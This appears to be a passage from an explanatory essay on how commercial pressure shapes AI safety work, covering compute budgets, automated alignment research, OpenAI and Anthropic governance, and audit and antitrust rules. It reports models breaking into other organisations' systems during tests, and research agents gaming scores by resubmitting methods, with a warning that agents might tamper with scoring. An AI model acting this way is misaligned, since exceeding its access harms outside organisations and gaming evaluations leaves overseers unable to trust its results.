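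In August 2026, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They made up a little under 3% of its roughly 5,300 employees the following month. Not all of them were doing safety work in the sense used here, since reliability mostly means keeping the service running for customers. The move shows that a developer can shift people away from products quickly when it has a strong reason, although it can't turn them into experienced alignment researchers as quickly.

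### How safety teams lose chips, people and time

When customers are waiting for compute, using a chip for safety research can cost a developer much more in lost sales than the chip's price. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. Moving $100 million of compute from customers to safety research could therefore cost up to $680 million in sales. The loss would probably be smaller, because additional customers may pay less than existing ones and the chips could come from capability research instead. But a manager with large purchase commitments to pay for still has a strong reason to refuse the transfer.

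Competition for scarce talent can also shrink safety teams. A team of 25 loses a fifth of its staff if five people accept better offers elsewhere. Departures may reduce a team's influence as well. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute, so his departure made it harder for the remaining researchers to get chips.

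Investors' expectations affect safety teams mainly through launch dates. A team that has to finish testing before a launch, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o, has to postpone research that might take years to produce results. A company can keep the same number of safety staff while assigning more of them to the next release. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models would also move staff toward release work, so such a shift would not necessarily be a result of commercial pressure.

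Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress. This suggests that competition affects how Anthropic uses its resources, although it was also campaigning for such coordination.

### Larger budgets and cheaper research

Complaints that safety's share of spending has fallen don't prove that safety budgets have been cut, because a smaller share of a larger total can be more money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion a year later. Anthropic has published no safety share for 2025, but if the share had halved from a hypothetical 12% to 6%, safety's compute budget would still have grown from $144 million to $356 million.

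Whether the larger budget would be enough depends on the work. A test that needs 1,000 chip-hours still needs 1,000 after the developer buys more chips. But looking for rare failures in a model that works on its own for days takes far more computing than checking its answers to short questions.

AI may also make some safety research much cheaper. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine AI agents worked on a safety problem for a total of 800 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

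Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated alignment research on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

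The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and didn't let the agents copy answers from a stronger model.

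On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test they had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the chips used for training and the staff who built the system, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this biases the agents' score upwards and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

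Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, raising its alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, close to the released version's 72%. The training needed only about 2,400 examples, though Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training. The score covers only the same ten problems, so it can't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general.

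The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts and reported none of them as a best method, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might tamper with the scoring.

The savings apply to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Someone still has to discover new failures and build reliable tests for them. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Two of the three also worked at Anthropic, which would benefit if automated safety research succeeded. The same kind of agent can also do capability research, where feedback is easier to get, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

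## Company structures and common rules meant to relieve the pressure

A developer that wants to slow down may face objections from its funders and lose customers and staff to rivals. It can protect itself from funders by denying them the power to replace the people who decide on releases, an approach OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried. Protection from rivals requires a rule that applies to them too, and Dario Amodei is among those asking for one.

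### How the need for money changed OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. It promised to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase it dropped when it first took investors' money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, trace the later changes largely to its need for capital.

| Year | Legal form | Source of money | What investors could earn | What the nonprofit kept |
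|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | Donations | Nothing | Everything |
| 2019 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit | $1 billion from Microsoft, later up to $13 billion | A fixed multiple of their investment | Full control and any profit above the cap |
| 2025 | Public benefit corporation under the nonprofit | SoftBank and other investors | Unlimited returns | The choice of directors, several vetoes and about 26% of the shares |

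Under a cap of ten times the original investment, for example, an investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $10 billion. OpenAI warned investors in the capped-profit company to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", and OpenAI's directors had no duty to protect that money. Microsoft held 49% of the company but learned only minutes in advance that the board was dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023. When an executive told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with their mission. After Altman returned, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

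In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to remove its profit cap and reduce the nonprofit to a shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter think the plan was at least partly a response to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, let OpenAI remove the cap but insisted that the nonprofit keep control.

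Microsoft also negotiated to keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that matches people at most work), whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. The restructuring that protected the nonprofit's control therefore committed OpenAI to another large expense, which it has to pay from revenue or new investment.

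The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has considerable formal power. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. On safety and security decisions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

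Investors holding two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can together remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period. Microsoft's 27% stake in October 2025 was about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation. If votes matched shares, the other investors couldn't have removed a director without Microsoft's support. Even with it, the Foundation would have chosen the replacements.

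Critics doubt that the Foundation will use these powers. Nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at first, although Delaware required at least two to be off it within a year. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, but it failed. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might be another, though it is unclear whether the Foundation's committee was involved. A director required to consider only the mission can also still favor speed, by arguing that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

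### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Fried and Reiter point out that neither Delaware's law nor its courts have explained how directors should carry out their duty to balance profit against other interests when these conflict. The duty therefore protects directors who choose caution but does little to make them choose it.

Anthropic divides control between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted.

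Anthropic's seven founders control the other three seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives them a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reported that any four founders can decide how to use it. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without payment.

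Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares. Employees hold a special class of shares that votes only on certain matters, and in thezvi's reading of the prospectus, employees and the founders can together overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could abolish the trust and remove its directors, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
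|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most of the board? | The Foundation chooses every director | The trust chooses four of seven |
| What can outside investors do? | Remove up to a third of the directors in a year | Vote without being able to win, or sell |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The board | The board, but not the trust directly |
| Who can overrule the Foundation or the trust? | Possibly the attorneys general, if it neglects its mission | The founders and employees together, in thezvi's reading |

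If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model and the trust objected, the trust could replace its four directors with people who would vote against the release. The founders couldn't prevent this with the Class F share alone, but they might if employees joined them. The trust is therefore better protected from outside investors than from the people who work at Anthropic.

### A year's delay

Suppose that each company's board decides to hold back its next model for a year. Investors object, and compute bills keep falling due.

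Neither company's investors could reverse the decision by voting. Anthropic's shareholders would also have little financial leverage for a while, because they have already invested their money. Zinner puts Anthropic's net proceeds from the listing and the private share sale at about $117 billion, for a total of $249 billion with the $132 billion it already held. He puts the commitments due in the year from October 2026 at $70.7 billion.

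If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year and other costs took 40% of it, the company would have about $40.7 billion for these bills and would need another $30 billion from its reserves. If revenue fell by half, it would need $50 billion, a fifth of those reserves. Google and AMD had also promised Anthropic financing that depended partly on later events. When Anthropic listed, they paid $12.5 billion of it immediately by buying shares, so a delay can no longer put that part at risk.

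OpenAI would be in a weaker position. At its third-quarter rate, it would have an operating loss of about $44 billion for the year even if no customers left. Its investors can't dismiss the board, but they can refuse to buy more shares or attach new conditions, as SoftBank did. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried said that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. A company that keeps needing money may eventually have to give up the control that was meant to protect it in exchange for funding.

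Voting control doesn't stop employees from leaving either. OpenAI's board had full legal control in November 2023 but gave way when employees threatened to leave. After a year without a new model, a developer's shares might be worth less and its rivals could offer researchers more interesting work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they might mind a lower share price less than other staff would. If a fall in the share price cost them $15 billion on paper, $3 billion of that would come from shares they meant to keep.

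### Control without accountability

The example assumes that the people in control want to be careful. The same votes would protect founders who wanted to hurry, and shareholders sometimes ask for more caution than managers do. The Straits Times cites Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings. They couldn't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who had voting control.

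Anthropic tries to relieve the pressure with a trust that can replace most of the board and has no financial interest in a quick release. But thezvi thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust hasn't publicly overruled the founders, so it is unclear how it would behave in a serious dispute.

Fried and Reiter worry that such guardians may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, then let that company keep selling there permanently. OpenAI's directors similarly dismissed Altman partly over safety, but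 he returned and most of them lost their seats. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because others can remove its guardians if they go too far, though this also makes it harder for the trust to insist on an expensive delay.

Two failures are a small sample, and OpenAI's directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman. Fried and Reiter's argument about competitors doesn't depend on those cases. They write that if only one or two developers have guardians, companies without guardians will take the profitable opportunities that the careful ones give up.

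### Rules for every developer

In the earlier example of six more weeks of tests, the developer gained $1 billion from a lower risk of accidents, but spent $50 million on the tests and lost $2 billion of profit to rivals. A common rule can make testing worthwhile by reducing the profit lost to rivals or by punishing developers that don't test.

A testing rule doesn't have to cover every rival. Suppose the $2 billion would go equally to four competitors. If three of them had to run the same tests, the developer would lose only $500 million, and testing would be worth its cost. If only two had to, the total cost would be $1.05 billion, slightly more than the benefit. This estimate is optimistic, because customers who won't wait would probably move to whichever competitor was still releasing models.

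| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it reduce the reward for moving first? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody | Only if employers fear losing staff |
| Outside evaluators inside developers | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | A little, if the evaluators can expose cut corners |
| An industry-wide limit on pace | Nobody yet | Yes, more than the other measures |
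| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Hardly |
| Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 | Every developer the law covers | Yes, if failing an audit is expensive enough |

The employees' letter had no legal force, but experienced researchers are hard to replace. If enough of them preferred to work for a slower developer, a company that moved first would lose staff instead of attracting them, though employees who sign a letter may not be willing to resign.

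In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

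Evaluators make it harder for a developer to hide skipped tests, though they don't slow it down. In the racing model where ignoring safety made a developer 25% faster, a 10% chance of exposure was enough to cancel the gain in market share. Evaluators could have a similar effect if they could publish their findings and customers cared about them. If they could report only to the company's managers, the managers would learn more, but the company's incentives would change little.

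On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord includes Meta, which hadn't joined the call to slow down. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but would keep any customers it gained by doing so.

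A law that requires audits, such as Illinois SB 315, can cover developers that would never volunteer for them. Its effect depends on its penalties and on what the auditors check. In the testing example, a developer gains $1.05 billion by skipping the tests if its rivals skip them too. If auditors had a 50% chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $2.1 billion to remove that gain. A much smaller fine could work if rivals obeyed the law, because the developer would then lose less by testing.

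Audits achieve less if they only compare a company's conduct with its own policy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies make allowances for what rivals do, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its policy even though competition had led it to do less safety work. A law that sets minimum tests would avoid this problem, but legislators would have to keep the tests up to date.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

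American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release new models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and the companies could charge more for their existing ones. A court might treat the agreement as a cartel, even if the executives made it because they were worried about safety.

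Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition benefits the public, and only Congress can make an exception. Encouragement from officials doesn't by itself make an agreement legal either, so the White House Accord wouldn't protect its signatories if they used it to fix release dates.

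Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Each company can slow down or admit evaluators on its own, and announce that it has done so. Companies can usually share methods for finding dangerous abilities, provided they don't also exchange prices or release plans. They may jointly ask for legislation, and can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. A law is the safest route to a common pace, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a private agreement with its rivals. Mynavi News reported that at the end of November Amodei was still arguing for regulation and proposed five principles for it.

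### Developers in other countries

An American law might slow American developers while Chinese ones continued. The best closed models have a four-month lead over open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. If American developers moved at half speed and the followers kept their pace, that lead would disappear in about eight months.

That probably overstates how quickly the followers would catch up. Slower leaders would give them less to copy, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. A six-week testing requirement would use up at most about a third of a four-month lead. A year-long pause would be hard to sustain without an agreement with China, and each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

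### Who would gain from common rules

Common rules can also protect established companies from newcomers. A $20 million annual audit, for example, would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Legislators can exempt smaller companies, as California did in 2025 when it limited the heavier duties in its frontier AI law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a newcomer that could afford a frontier training run, the audit would be a small expense, about 1% of the cost of the run.

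A slowdown could benefit established companies much more than audits would. Existing models would keep their value for longer, and developers could postpone paying for successors. Anthropic shared first place on a leading index of model capability when Amodei published his September essay, so he had a commercial reason to favor a slowdown. Other companies' responses only partly matched their commercial interests. OpenAI, which shared the lead, agreed with him, and Meta, a latecomer, didn't. But Musk also agreed, although xAI was behind and its parent company rents computing to Anthropic. None of them had to give anything up to express an opinion.

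A rule can be good even if its supporters are self-interested, and it can be designed to give leaders less of an advantage. For example, it could restrict only models more capable than any already released, so that followers could still catch up. Leaders might oppose such a rule because it would reduce their advantage. It could also leave several developers almost level when the restriction ended, and Armstrong and colleagues' racing model predicts the least safety in that situation. Testing requirements would therefore have to continue after any temporary limit on pace ended.
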